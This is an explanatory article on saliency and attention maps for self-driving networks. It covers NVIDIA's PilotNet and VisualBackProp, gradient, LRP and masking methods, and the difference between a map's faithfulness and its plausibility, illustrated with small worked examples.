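# Saliency and attention maps for driving networks: how they are made, whether they are faithful, and how people judge them

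## What is a saliency map of a driving network, and what is it supposed to show?

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores, each of which is meant to show how much one region of a picture influenced a neural network's output. Researchers usually draw the grid as a heat map, with warm colours for high scores, and lay it over the picture. A driving network is a neural network that turns sensor input, most often camera images, into a steering command, a set of detected objects or a planned path. Training sets the very large number of weights that determine the network's behaviour, so nobody can find the reason for a turn or a stop by reading the program. Saliency maps are a standard way to look for that reason.

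For example, *TuringPAI*, by the Foundation Model Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng (2026), shows maps for a network that takes images from seven cameras and outputs the car's path over the next six seconds as a sequence of 72 points. In a daytime left turn, the map for the planned path marks the car directly ahead, a cyclist on the right, and a pedestrian at the front left near the crossing. In a left turn at night, it marks the traffic signal and the back of the SUV in front.

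In the daytime picture, the high score on the pedestrian does not show whether she made the planned path slower or faster, and a map of one frame gives no information about the next. A driver who looks at the picture is likely to read more into the map and conclude that the network has registered the pedestrian and is allowing for her. The driver may then believe that the path would have been different without her, and that the next pedestrian is safe too.

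XPeng's engineers interpret their own maps more cautiously. They compressed the visual information that reaches the later stages of the network, then used the maps to check whether the compressed version still depended on the same things as the full one. They call this comparison qualitative and write only of cues "associated with" the planned path. The compressed version's maps tended to have weaker colour on sky, buildings and vegetation, which is an improvement if the colour tracks influence on the planned path.

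### Three kinds of driving network

The simplest driving network turns an image into a steering command. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) traces the idea to ALVINN, a tiny network Pomerleau built in 1989 that could steer a car on public roads. NVIDIA's PilotNet is a later and larger version. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes how PilotNet takes a single image from a front camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. (On a straight road, r is infinite and 1/r is zero.) The training data pair each image with what a human driver did at that moment, but don't label lanes. PilotNet is an end-to-end network, meaning its makers train it from sensor input to driving output without hand-designed stages in between.

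An object detector outputs boxes around cars, pedestrians and signs, each with a label and a confidence score, and other software decides what to do about them. This is the modular design, in which perception feeds planning and planning feeds control. In *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, a review of 84 publications, Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024) observe that engineers can trace an error to its source more easily in a modular system than in an end-to-end one. Modular systems still use saliency maps. For example, one traffic-sign recogniser in the review checks its label for the sign ahead by comparing the sign's saliency map with a stored map for that class of sign.

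A planner outputs a path, as XPeng's network does. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses three planners, UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD. All three are end-to-end networks that take six camera views and return a series of future positions for the car.

The kind of output matters because most maps explain a single number. PilotNet's output is already a single number. For a detector, the number is typically the confidence of one chosen box, so a street with nine cars can have nine maps. A path consists of many numbers, so whoever makes the map has to decide how to measure a change in it. Yang and colleagues use the distance between the original path and the path the planner returns after they alter the images. Another team could use only the final position, or only the speed. Two maps of the same planner in the same scene may therefore differ because their makers measured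 the change differently.

### Feature maps, activations and gradients

PilotNet has nine layers: one normalisation layer, five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. The grid is five by five in PilotNet's first three convolutional layers. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid called a feature map, and each number in it is an activation. A high activation means that the patch beneath the weights resembles their pattern, such as a bright diagonal edge. The next layer does the same to the feature maps, so it responds to combinations of those patterns. A convolutional network learns its patterns during training, whereas engineers used to design them by hand.

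Feature maps keep the layout of the scene but usually get coarser from layer to layer. The steering network in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) reduces an image of 80 by 160 pixels to a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers in each. A map drawn from that grid has 200 cells. Kim and Canny enlarge it eightfold in each direction and blur it to fit the image, so the displayed map looks more detailed than it is.

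Fully connected layers do not preserve the spatial layout of the image. Each number in them depends on a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer, and the last number is the steering command. An activation in a feature map shows that a pattern is present in the image, but the pattern may have little or no effect on the steering, because the weights in later layers may be close to zero or cancel each other out.

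One measure of a pixel's effect on the output is the gradient $\partial y/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output $y$ changes when the value $x_i$ of pixel $i$ changes very slightly and every other pixel stays the same. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient for all pixels at once. Because the gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, it can miss pixels that matter. If a detector's confidence in a pedestrian has levelled off at 0.99, making her coat a shade darker barely changes it, so the gradient is near zero, even though deleting her from the image would make her bounding box disappear. Integrated Gradients, the method behind the XPeng maps, deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image.

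### Post-hoc maps and attention maps

The XPeng maps are post-hoc, meaning that the engineers compute them from an already trained network without changing the network or how the car drives.

An attention map has a different origin. Some networks contain a stage that computes a number for each location in the feature maps, the attention weight, and uses it to scale how much of that location's features it passes on. In Kim and Canny's network the weight of location $i$ is

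$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)},$$

where $e_i$ is a score that a small trained layer computes from the features at that location and from a memory of earlier frames. The weights are positive and sum to one. The network multiplies the features of each location by $\alpha_i$ and hands the products to the layers that produce the steering command. An attention map is these weights drawn over the input as a heat map. Unlike a post-hoc map, it shows something that the network needs in order to run: change the weights and the steering may change too.

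This is a large part of why people use attention maps as explanations, just as they use post-hoc maps. The weights look like a record of what the network selected, and a location with a weight of zero passes nothing on. Attention maps are also a by-product of a calculation the network performs anyway, so they take little extra computation, which Kuznietsov and colleagues list as an advantage. Kim and Canny point out that the map is available instantly for every frame of video.

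A high weight supports a weaker conclusion than a weight of zero, because it shows only that the network passed the features on to later layers, which may not use them. Kim and Canny describe this in their own maps, where attention falls on trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs often appear. The attention stage has to pass on everything that might matter, and the later layers determine what affects the output. Kim and Canny therefore blanked out each highlighted blob in turn and removed from the map those that had no effect on the output.

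Later work gives more reasons for caution. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary attention to the path planner ChauffeurNet produced vague maps that did not make the planner easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues warn that in modern planners with many components, the internal attention may no longer correspond to positions in the image. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues knew that machine-learning researchers dispute whether attention explains anything, but they included attention maps in their survey, *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), because they considered such maps useful even if ineffective in some cases. That is reasonable for a survey, but anyone using a particular map still has to check whether it is one of the ineffective ones.

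### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. These terms come from research on language models, but they apply to images without much difficulty. A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it matches what influenced the network's output, and plausible to the degree that it matches what people expect or find reasonable.

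Suppose a planner learned to slow down before crossings from recordings in which a parked delivery van happened to stand near most of the crossings where the human driver slowed. The planner has come to depend on the van, which is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right output in the training data but does not cause it on the road. If the car now slows in a scene with both a van and a pedestrian, a map that colours the pedestrian is plausible but unfaithful, because the planner is responding to the van. A faithful map would colour the van, though many viewers would think it was a bad map. An engineer who sees only the first map will probably approve the planner and miss a fault that needs fixing.

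Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of an explanation's faithfulness should not involve human judgement of its quality, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. This seems right at least when people approve of a map. A map that highlights the cars and pedestrians will look right whether it reflects how the network works or only which objects stand out in the scene. An odd-looking map is more informative because it gives people a reason to investigate.

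A map can also be useful without showing how the network made its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

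Tests of faithfulness therefore examine the network and don't involve viewers. A masking test removes a region from the input and measures how the output changes. Deletion and insertion are masking tests that remove or restore pixels in order of saliency and track the output as they do so. A randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones to see whether the map changes, as a faithful map should. All of these tests are proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg thought strict faithfulness would probably never be found and asked researchers to measure degrees of it.

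Researchers who specialize in driving also don't assume that saliency maps are faithful. In *Explaining vision-based driving models*, a talk from the car-parts maker Valeo, Zablocki (2025) first calls the maps "not always faithful" and then, in a closing table, gives them a "No" for faithfulness. The same table gives a "Yes" to altered images that flip a network's decision. That is his own line of research, so the "No" deserves somewhat less weight.

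### Who wants the maps, and for what

The people who want explanations of a self-driving car do not all need the same thing from a saliency map. Omeiza and colleagues sort them into three groups: end-users, such as passengers and pedestrians; developers and technicians; and regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. Kim and Canny named much the same audiences four years earlier.

Engineers want to use saliency maps to find faults because, according to Zablocki, nobody can test every situation and the objective a network is trained on differs from the goal on the road. XPeng's comparison of two versions of a planner is one current use. Yang and colleagues use the maps in a way that doesn't require anyone to look at them. They reduce each map to three statistics: how concentrated the scores are overall, how far they spread within each camera view, and how unevenly they fall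 across the six cameras. They then use these statistics to predict whether the planned path will run into something. Given one path that collides and one that does not, the prediction ranks the colliding path as riskier about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a control, the team made the same prediction from the number and position of objects in the scene, which gave 55% to 64%.

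This is a moderate signal, and it comes from open-loop testing, which scores a network's outputs on recorded data. A "collision" here is an overlap between the planned path and an obstacle in the recording. In closed-loop testing, the outputs control a real or simulated car, so a bad output changes what the cameras see next. The result is evidence that the maps carry information about risk, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary tool illustrates how a map could do so without being faithful.

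A heat map may also fail to satisfy the engineer developing the steering system, a doubt that *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) raises about Kim and Canny's maps. Knowing that the lower left of the image mattered does not tell the engineer what the network identified it as, or what to change.

Bojarski and colleagues made PilotNet's maps both to build trust in the car and to improve the system, and a monitor in their test car displayed the highlighted regions during the drive. Omeiza and colleagues set the more demanding aim of calibrated trust, which means trust that matches what the car can do. Poorly calibrated trust leads people to leave a good system unused or to rely on a system where it fails. A plausible map is likely to raise trust whether the network is good or bad, and that increase could be justified only if the map is faithful.

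*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes consumers and regulators who want to establish whether a bad decision by the car caused an accident. Omeiza and colleagues use a case from the UN's International Telecommunication Union in which a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. If the car's recorder kept the camera images and investigators can still run the same version of the network, they can compute a post-hoc map months later and see whether the pixels that showed Molly influenced the planned path. An unfaithful map could lead them to blame the planner for ignoring Molly when it had reacted to her, or to clear it when it had not. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.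 They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

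## How did NVIDIA map the image regions that influence steering, and was the map correct?

NVIDIA's engineers first looked inside PilotNet by displaying its feature maps. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* shows the activations of the first two convolutional layers for two images. For an unpaved road, the activations trace the road's outline. For a forest with no road, they contain mostly noise. The paper presents this as a demonstration that the network learned to detect useful road features with only the human driver's steering angle as a training signal. The activations suggest that the early layers respond to road edges, but they don't show that these responses influence the steering command.

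Later the same year, Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) described in *VisualBackProp* a way to merge the feature maps of all the convolutional layers into one saliency map. They wanted a debugging tool that could run in the car in real time, using less computation than the network needs to produce a steering command. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) then applied the method to PilotNet and tested whether the highlighted regions control the steering.

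### PilotNet's layers

PilotNet receives the camera image as three planes, one for brightness and two for colour. The first three of its five convolutional layers slide a five-by-five grid across their input two steps at a time, roughly halving the width and height at each layer. The last two slide a three-by-three grid one step at a time. The output, 1/r, is negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The network has about 27 million connections but only about 250,000 parameters, because a convolutional layer reuses the same weights at every position.

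Each activation in the first layer depends on a patch of the image 5 pixels across. The grid sizes and steps imply that this patch grows to 13, 29, 45 and finally 61 pixels in the later layers, so an activation in the last convolutional layer reflects a fairly large piece of the scene.

NVIDIA's engineers designed the fully connected layers to control the steering, but they warned that end-to-end training leaves no clear boundary between the part of the network that extracts features and the part that steers.

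### From feature maps to a mask

VisualBackProp uses a network's coarse, deep feature maps to filter the detailed ones near the image, which respond to many things that are irrelevant to steering. The intuition is that training should have left the deep maps mostly with information that matters for the output.

The method uses the activations available once the network has produced its steering command. These are never negative, because each convolutional layer ends by replacing negative values with zero. The method first averages the feature maps within each layer to get one map per layer. It then enlarges the deepest averaged map to the size of the next one towards the image and multiplies the two position by position. It enlarges the product, multiplies it by the next map, and repeats this until it reaches the image. Finally, it rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. Bojarski and colleagues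 call the result a visualization mask.

To enlarge a map, the method copies each value over the patch that the convolutional layer's filter covered at that position, and adds the copies where patches overlap. This is a deconvolution with the same filter size and stride as the convolutional layer, with every weight set to 1 and every bias set to 0.

Suppose a network has two convolutional layers and its image is a strip of four places. The deeper layer's averaged map is [1.0, 0.5], and each value covers two places.

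| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep map, enlarged | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shallow map | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Mask, rescaled | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

The last row comes from subtracting the smallest product, 0.05, from each product and dividing by the range, 0.75. Place 3 has two and a half times the activation of place 1 in the shallow map, but their values in the mask are close because the deep map is only half as strong on the right.

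### The mask leaves out the steering layers

We can give this small network a steering layer that multiplies the left value of the deep map by 0 and the right value by 0.4, then adds the results. The output is 0.2, a right turn, and depends only on the right half of the strip, but the mask still peaks at place 2, in the left half. Changing the 0.4 to −0.4 makes the car turn left without changing the mask.

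In PilotNet, too, VisualBackProp starts at the last convolutional layer, so it never uses the weights of the three fully connected layers. Replacing all of those weights with random numbers would make the car steer erratically but would not change the mask for any given image. VisualBackProp would therefore fail a randomisation test limited to those layers.

The mask can still be related to steering. During training, corrections to the convolutional layers pass back through the fully connected layers, so the convolutional layers tend to learn patterns that help the network steer. Bojarski and colleagues show masks for one road picture at six points in training, from a tenth of the way through the first pass over the data to the end of the 32nd, and the lane markings gradually emerge. The mask reflects what the convolutional layers have learned, but it can't show which of the patterns they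 detect in a particular frame the fully connected layers use to steer.

### What the theorem proves

The 2016 paper also offers a mathematical justification. It treats the value of each pixel as a quantity that flows through the network. Each connection multiplies the flow by its weight, and each neuron's bias takes some of the flow away. On this account the contribution of pixel $X$ is

$$\phi(X) = \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} \frac{a_e}{a_e + b_e}\, w_e .$$

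Here $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's value. The sum runs over every path $P$ from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product runs over the connections $e$ on that path. For each connection, $w_e$ is the learned weight, $a_e$ is the activation of the neuron it leads to, and $b_e$ is that neuron's bias. The fraction is the share of the neuron's input that remains after removing the bias's contribution.

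VisualBackProp computes something else:

$$\phi_{\mathrm{VBP}}(X) = c \, \gamma(X) \sum_{P} \prod_{e \in P} a_e ,$$

where $c$ is a constant that is the same for every pixel. The learned weights have dropped out. They still have an indirect effect, because they help determine the activations, but the formula no longer takes into account how strongly one neuron affected the next, or in which direction.

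The difference is easiest to see in a network without biases, where the fraction equals 1. The contribution formula then multiplies only weights, while VisualBackProp multiplies only activations. Suppose two pixels, each with a value of 1, feed a single neuron through weights of 2 and −1, giving it an activation of 1. By the contribution formula, the pixels contribute 2 and −1. VisualBackProp gives them equal scores, although one raised the activation and the other lowered it.

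The paper's theorem proves that the algorithm computes the second formula, which guarantees that a pixel scores zero if every path from it runs through an inactive neuron. The theorem does not prove that the second formula is close to the first. The paper's only argument for that is a remark that small filters keep the number of paths small, so the formulas differ little in practice.

This remark isn't convincing. It gives no bound on the error, and in the example above the scores are wrong even though each pixel has only one path. Pixels also have many paths by the paper's own way of counting. In both steering networks that the authors trained, the first layer has 32 feature maps and a three-by-three filter, so a typical pixel connects to 288 neurons in that layer alone, and nine more convolutional layers follow. A footnote suggests that the two formulas might still rank the pixels in nearly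 the same order, which would be good enough for a heat map, but the authors leave the question to future work.

The contribution formula also stops at the last convolutional layer, so it defines a pixel's contribution to the feature maps rather than to the steering output, 1/r. Even a perfect match between the formulas would therefore not show what influences steering. Bojarski and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they write in 2017 that the mask shows which regions "contribute most to the output of the network".

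*Attentional Bottleneck* raises a different objection, that deconvolution-based methods give a richer account of how a pixel contributes to the output but no formal account of how a larger feature does. The 2016 paper claims that its method identifies sets of pixels that contribute together. Neighbouring pixels do tend to get similar scores when they feed the same active neurons, but the formula gives no score for a whole object such as a parked car.

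### Faster than the alternative, and similar to the eye

The 2016 paper compares VisualBackProp with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that distributes the network's output backwards through the neurons of each layer to the pixels. The team trained two steering networks on 190,000 road images from a public Udacity data set and computed both kinds of map for test images. On the same graphics card, VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per map and LRP took 24.6. PilotNet ran at 30 frames per second in the car, which leaves about 33 milliseconds per frame, so on similar hardware LRP would have taken most of that time.

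Bojarski and colleagues report, from looking at the pictures, that the two methods produce very similar masks. They say in a footnote that the performance of visualisation methods is hard to measure and that no standardised measure exists. A measure did exist, even if it may not have been a standard one. They chose LRP for comparison because an earlier study had tested methods by altering regions of the image and found LRP better than its competitors. They could have evaluated their own masks the same way.

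Similarity to LRP would be good evidence if someone had already shown that LRP was right about these networks. The two methods also cover different parts of the network, since only LRP includes the fully connected layers. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that such comparisons are unfair, and found that some methods performed essentially the same once they were applied at the same depth. The comparison would have been more informative if it had included LRP maps that start from the last convolutional layer, to see what the fully connected layers add.

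The paper also interprets individual masks by eye. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappears and the highlighting moves to the right one, as one would hope. In a sharp turn where the predicted steering-wheel angle is off by more than 20 degrees, the highlighted cue looks poor. The paper calls this a correlation between large errors and low-quality cues, but a few pictures can't establish one.

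### The pixel-shift experiment

In the 2017 paper, NVIDIA's researchers wrote that the highlighted objects "clearly appear to be ones that should influence steering", but they still ran an experiment to test whether they actually did.

NVIDIA's researchers computed the mask for each of 200 images and selected the pixels with scores above a threshold. They extended these salient regions outwards by 30 pixels and treated everything else as background. They then made three series of altered images, shifting only the salient regions sideways in the first, only the background in the second, and the whole image in the third. For each size of shift, they measured the median change in PilotNet's output across the 200 images.

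When NVIDIA's researchers shifted the salient regions, the steering output changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The researchers were therefore confident that their method finds "the most important regions in the image for determining steering".

Moving pixels sideways was a good choice for this network because it had been trained to respond to such shifts. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that an early version kept drifting off the path, apparently because it had not learned to recover when the vehicle pointed in the wrong direction. The team fixed this by shifting entire training images left or right and pairing them with a steering correction. A shifted image therefore resembles the view from a car that has turned slightly, and the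 right response is to steer back. When the salient regions indicate one heading and the background indicates another, PilotNet's output mostly follows the salient regions.

This is a causal test, because the experimenters changed part of the input and measured the effect on the output. The test includes the fully connected layers, since any change in 1/r has to pass through them. It therefore provides evidence, at least for this one trained network, about the step that the algorithm and the theorem leave out.

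The dilation makes the result harder to interpret. According to the paper, NVIDIA dilated the regions because deeper activations depend on larger patches of the image, and chose the amount empirically. Thirty pixels does fit PilotNet's layers, since each activation in the last convolutional layer depends on a patch 61 pixels across, which extends 30 pixels on either side of its centre. But early versions of PilotNet took an image of only 209 by 65 pixels. If NVIDIA dilated the regions at that scale and in every direction, a single highlighted pixel halfway up the image would grow into a block almost as tall as the image and more than a quarter as wide. Highlighting a lane marking on each side of the road might then leave very little background to move. The paper doesn't report how much of each image counted as salient, so it's hard to know how impressive the difference between the two series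 is.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, sets the standard that an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. The shift experiment provides evidence only about whether the mask includes all of those regions. If moving the background does little, the mask has probably not missed much, but the dilated regions could still include a lot of road surface that has no influence.

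The experiment also can't show which of the highlighted objects affected the steering. In one image from the test car, the mask highlights a partly hidden construction vehicle. As far as the authors knew, no vehicle of that kind had appeared in the training data. They count atypical vehicles and roadside bushes among the subtle features that PilotNet learned to recognise. But they moved everything salient at once, so the lane markings and road edges could have produced the whole effect. They would have had to move the construction vehicle alone to find out whether it affected the steering.

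Cutting out part of an image and sliding it sideways also makes the image unnatural. The shift leaves a gap on one side, covers something up on the other and breaks lines where the pieces meet. The paper doesn't explain what filled the gaps. PilotNet had not trained on images like this, so some of the change in its output may be a response to the damage. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the way researchers replace pixels can distort this kind of test. However, the boundary between the two pieces is the same whether the salient regions or the background move, so broken lines alone are unlikely to explain why moving one had so much more effect than moving the other.

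A median also describes only the typical image. The background could have controlled the steering in dozens of the 200 images without changing the median much, and those images would matter most to a safety engineer.

I think the biggest omission is that no other map went through the same experiment.

NVIDIA did not run the same test with LRP, with the averaged feature map of the first layer alone, or with a fixed block over the middle of the road. Lane markings and road edges are high-contrast lines, so a simple edge detector might have done just as well after a dilation of 30 pixels. The result supports the coarse claim that, for this network and a typical image, the areas around the highlighted pixels carry most of the information that sets the steering. It doesn't show that VisualBackProp finds those areas better than a cruder method would, or that the fine detail in the mask is correct.

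### In the test car and in later research

By 2020 PilotNet had more convolutional layers, and it output a trajectory of 100 points spaced one metre apart instead of a steering command. The monitor in the test car still showed a saliency map, with the most influential regions in bright green. In examples from Bojarski and colleagues, the map highlights the boundary between grass and pavement on a narrow road without lane markings, and the lower parts of parked cars on a residential street.

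In this version, the network produces seven trajectories at once: one for staying in the lane, four for the two halves of a lane change to the left or right, and two for the branches of a split such as an exit ramp. All seven use the same convolutional layers and differ only in the fully connected layers. The saliency map leaves out the fully connected layers, so it is the same for all seven trajectories. A safety operator would see the same green regions whether the car was about to stay in its lane or take the exit.

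The 2020 report lists the map among its tools for finding hidden bugs. Such tools are important because a network with a mistake in its design or training often still drives passably. However, the report gives no example of a bug that the map exposed. When one version of the network exploited simulation artefacts, the team was alerted by its unexpected lane changes in simulation.

Other researchers quickly adopted the method, and *Deep Steering* (2017) modified it by adding each layer's averaged feature map back to the product before moving to the next layer. In the four-place example, this turns the product into [0.4, 1.6, 0.75, 0.15], and the rescaled score of place 3 rises from 0.27 to 0.41. Detail from the shallow layers now counts for more, and a place can keep a positive score even where the deeper map is zero, so the theorem's one guarantee no longer holds. The paper reports that its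 maps highlight lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley. The silhouette may have helped the network steer, but the added step would preserve such a strong edge anyway.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls VisualBackProp a "computationally efficient heuristic", which seems fair. The survey notes that researchers had also applied it to segmented images, in which colours mark the type of object, and to flat projections of laser scanner data.

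*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second model to predict the size of PilotNet's steering errors from the masks. The researchers took the masks from a weakly trained PilotNet so that there would be more failures to learn from. *Explaining Autonomous Driving Actions with Visual Question Answering* (2023) described VisualBackProp as proven effective for detecting failure cases. As with Yang and colleagues' collision predictions, success at predicting failures does not show that the masks are faithful.

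VisualBackProp is still in use. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, compare several kinds of recurrent network, which keep a memory of earlier frames, on a lane-keeping task. Each recurrent network has 19 neurons and takes its input from a convolutional network. Farsang and Grosu compute VisualBackProp masks with and without random noise in the image and measure how similar the two masks are. The masks change least in one biologically inspired family of networks, and the researchers count this towards that family's interpretability.

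The published version of VisualBackProp computes its masks from the convolutional feature maps alone, without using the recurrent neurons being compared. Any differences between the masks must therefore come from the convolutional layers, which training may have shaped differently for each kind of recurrent network. The similarity score also measures stability rather than faithfulness, since a mask that stayed the same for every image would score a perfect 1.

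## How do gradient and masking methods produce maps for steering, detection and planning?

Gradient and masking methods take into account the layers that produce the steering command, whereas VisualBackProp stops before them. Gradient methods work back from the output through the network's weights, and masking methods build a map from many tests that each mask part of the input.

An example small enough to work out by hand shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a network steers round a bend with the help of two cues, a painted lane marking L and a kerb K. Each has the value 1 when the camera can see it and 0 when it can't. The output is

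$$y = \min(L + K,\ 1),$$

where 1 is all the steering the bend requires. Either cue is enough by itself. In the current frame both are visible, so L = K = 1 and y = 1.

### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map shows the gradient $\partial y/\partial x_i$ for every pixel, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the example, L + K is 2, but the output stops rising once the sum reaches 1, so a slight change in either cue doesn't affect the output and both gradients are zero. The map is blank, even though removing both cues would make the car drive straight on.

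Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that if an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the network's outputs also differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients can break this rule, which the paper treats as a basic defect.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced, uses gradients at a late convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. For each feature map $A^k$ in that layer, it averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions to get one weight:

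$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the locations that raise the output. Computing the map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and the output can be any number that varies smoothly with the feature maps. In the bend example, the gradients are zero at every layer before the flat step, so this map is blank as well.

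A Grad-CAM map is as coarse as the layer it comes from, which is 14 by 14 cells for the image classifiers in the Grad-CAM paper. PilotNet's filter sizes and steps imply that the feature maps in its last convolutional layer are only one cell high and fewer than twenty wide. A Grad-CAM map from that layer could show whether a cue was on the left or the right, but not whether it was on the road or in the sky.

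### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method behind XPeng's maps, avoids the flat spot by summing gradients between a baseline input $x'$ and the real input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $F$ is the network and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the baseline is L = K = 0 and both cues rise together. The gradient for each cue is 1 until both reach 0.5, where their sum is 1, and 0 after that. Each integral is therefore 0.5, and so is each score.

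The two scores add up to 1, the full difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove it for every network whose function is smooth almost everywhere. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and they report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. However, the method examines only the images on the line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, these are darkened copies of the scene, so the method doesn't examine how the network behaves on scenes altered in other ways.

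### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the method that Bojarski and colleagues compared with VisualBackProp. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, give its general rule for passing the output back from one layer to the next as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j} z_{jk}}\, R_k ,$$

where $R_k$ is the share of the output that neuron $k$ has received and $z_{jk}$ measures how much neuron $j$ in the layer below contributed to it. The sum in the denominator includes the bias. One common choice is $z_{jk} = a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$, where $a_j$ is the activation, $w_{jk}$ the weight, $w_{jk}^+$ the same weight with negative values set to zero, and $\gamma$ a number the user picks to favour positive weights. The whole map takes one forward and one backward pass.

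LRP's scores for the bend depend on how the network computes the output. One network could compute it as 1 − ReLU(1 − L − K). Its only hidden neuron is inactive when both cues are visible, so the whole output comes from the bias and each cue scores zero. Another network could compute ReLU(L + K) − ReLU(L + K − 1), which gives the same output as the first for every value the cues can take. For this second network, LRP with $\gamma = 1$ gives each cue 4/9, or about 0.44, and the bias the remaining 1/9.

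Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for this reason. They hold that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same map, a requirement they call implementation invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection. Letzgus and colleagues value LRP for its speed and because, they report, its scores tend to come closer to Shapley values as $\gamma$ grows. Shapley values credit each feature with its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the features. In the bend example, the Shapley value of each cue is 0.5. As $\gamma$ grows, LRP approaches 0.5 in the second network but stays at zero in the first. The invariance objection seems decisive for an accident investigator, because two cars that would behave identically on every road could get different maps.

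### Masking one patch, or many at random

The oldest masking method slides a square patch over the image and records how much the output drops at each position. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the image with patch $i$ covered, the score is

$$S_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Occlusion needs one run of the network per patch position. For an image of 80 by 160 pixels, the size Kim and Canny used, a patch 10 pixels wide that moves 5 pixels at a time takes 465 runs. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced very similar maps with far less computation, at least for their image classifiers.

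In the bend example, the similarity is exact but unhelpful. Covering either the lane marking or the kerb alone leaves the other visible, so y stays at 1. Only a patch that covers both shows that the whole output depends on them.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many places at once, at random, without using anything inside the network. If each mask $M_n$ keeps a location with probability $p$, and there are $N$ masks, the score of location $i$ is

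$$S(i) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i),$$

which is roughly the average output over the masks that keep location $i$ visible. (The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel.) With $p$ at one half, there are four equally likely cases for the two cues, and y is 1 in all of them except the one in which both are hidden. The average is 1 over the masks that keep the marking and 1 over those that keep the kerb. For a patch of sky that has no effect at all, the average is 0.75. RISE therefore ranks both cues above the sky, but its scores make sense only by comparison with each other, and a moderately warm colour may mean no influence.

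The number of possible masks doubles with every cell in the grid, so RISE can only sample them. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, report that the original method used 8,000 runs per image for a 7 by 7 grid.

| Method | Lane marking | Kerb | Sky | Cost per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | one forward and one backward pass |
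| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 0 | one forward and a partial backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
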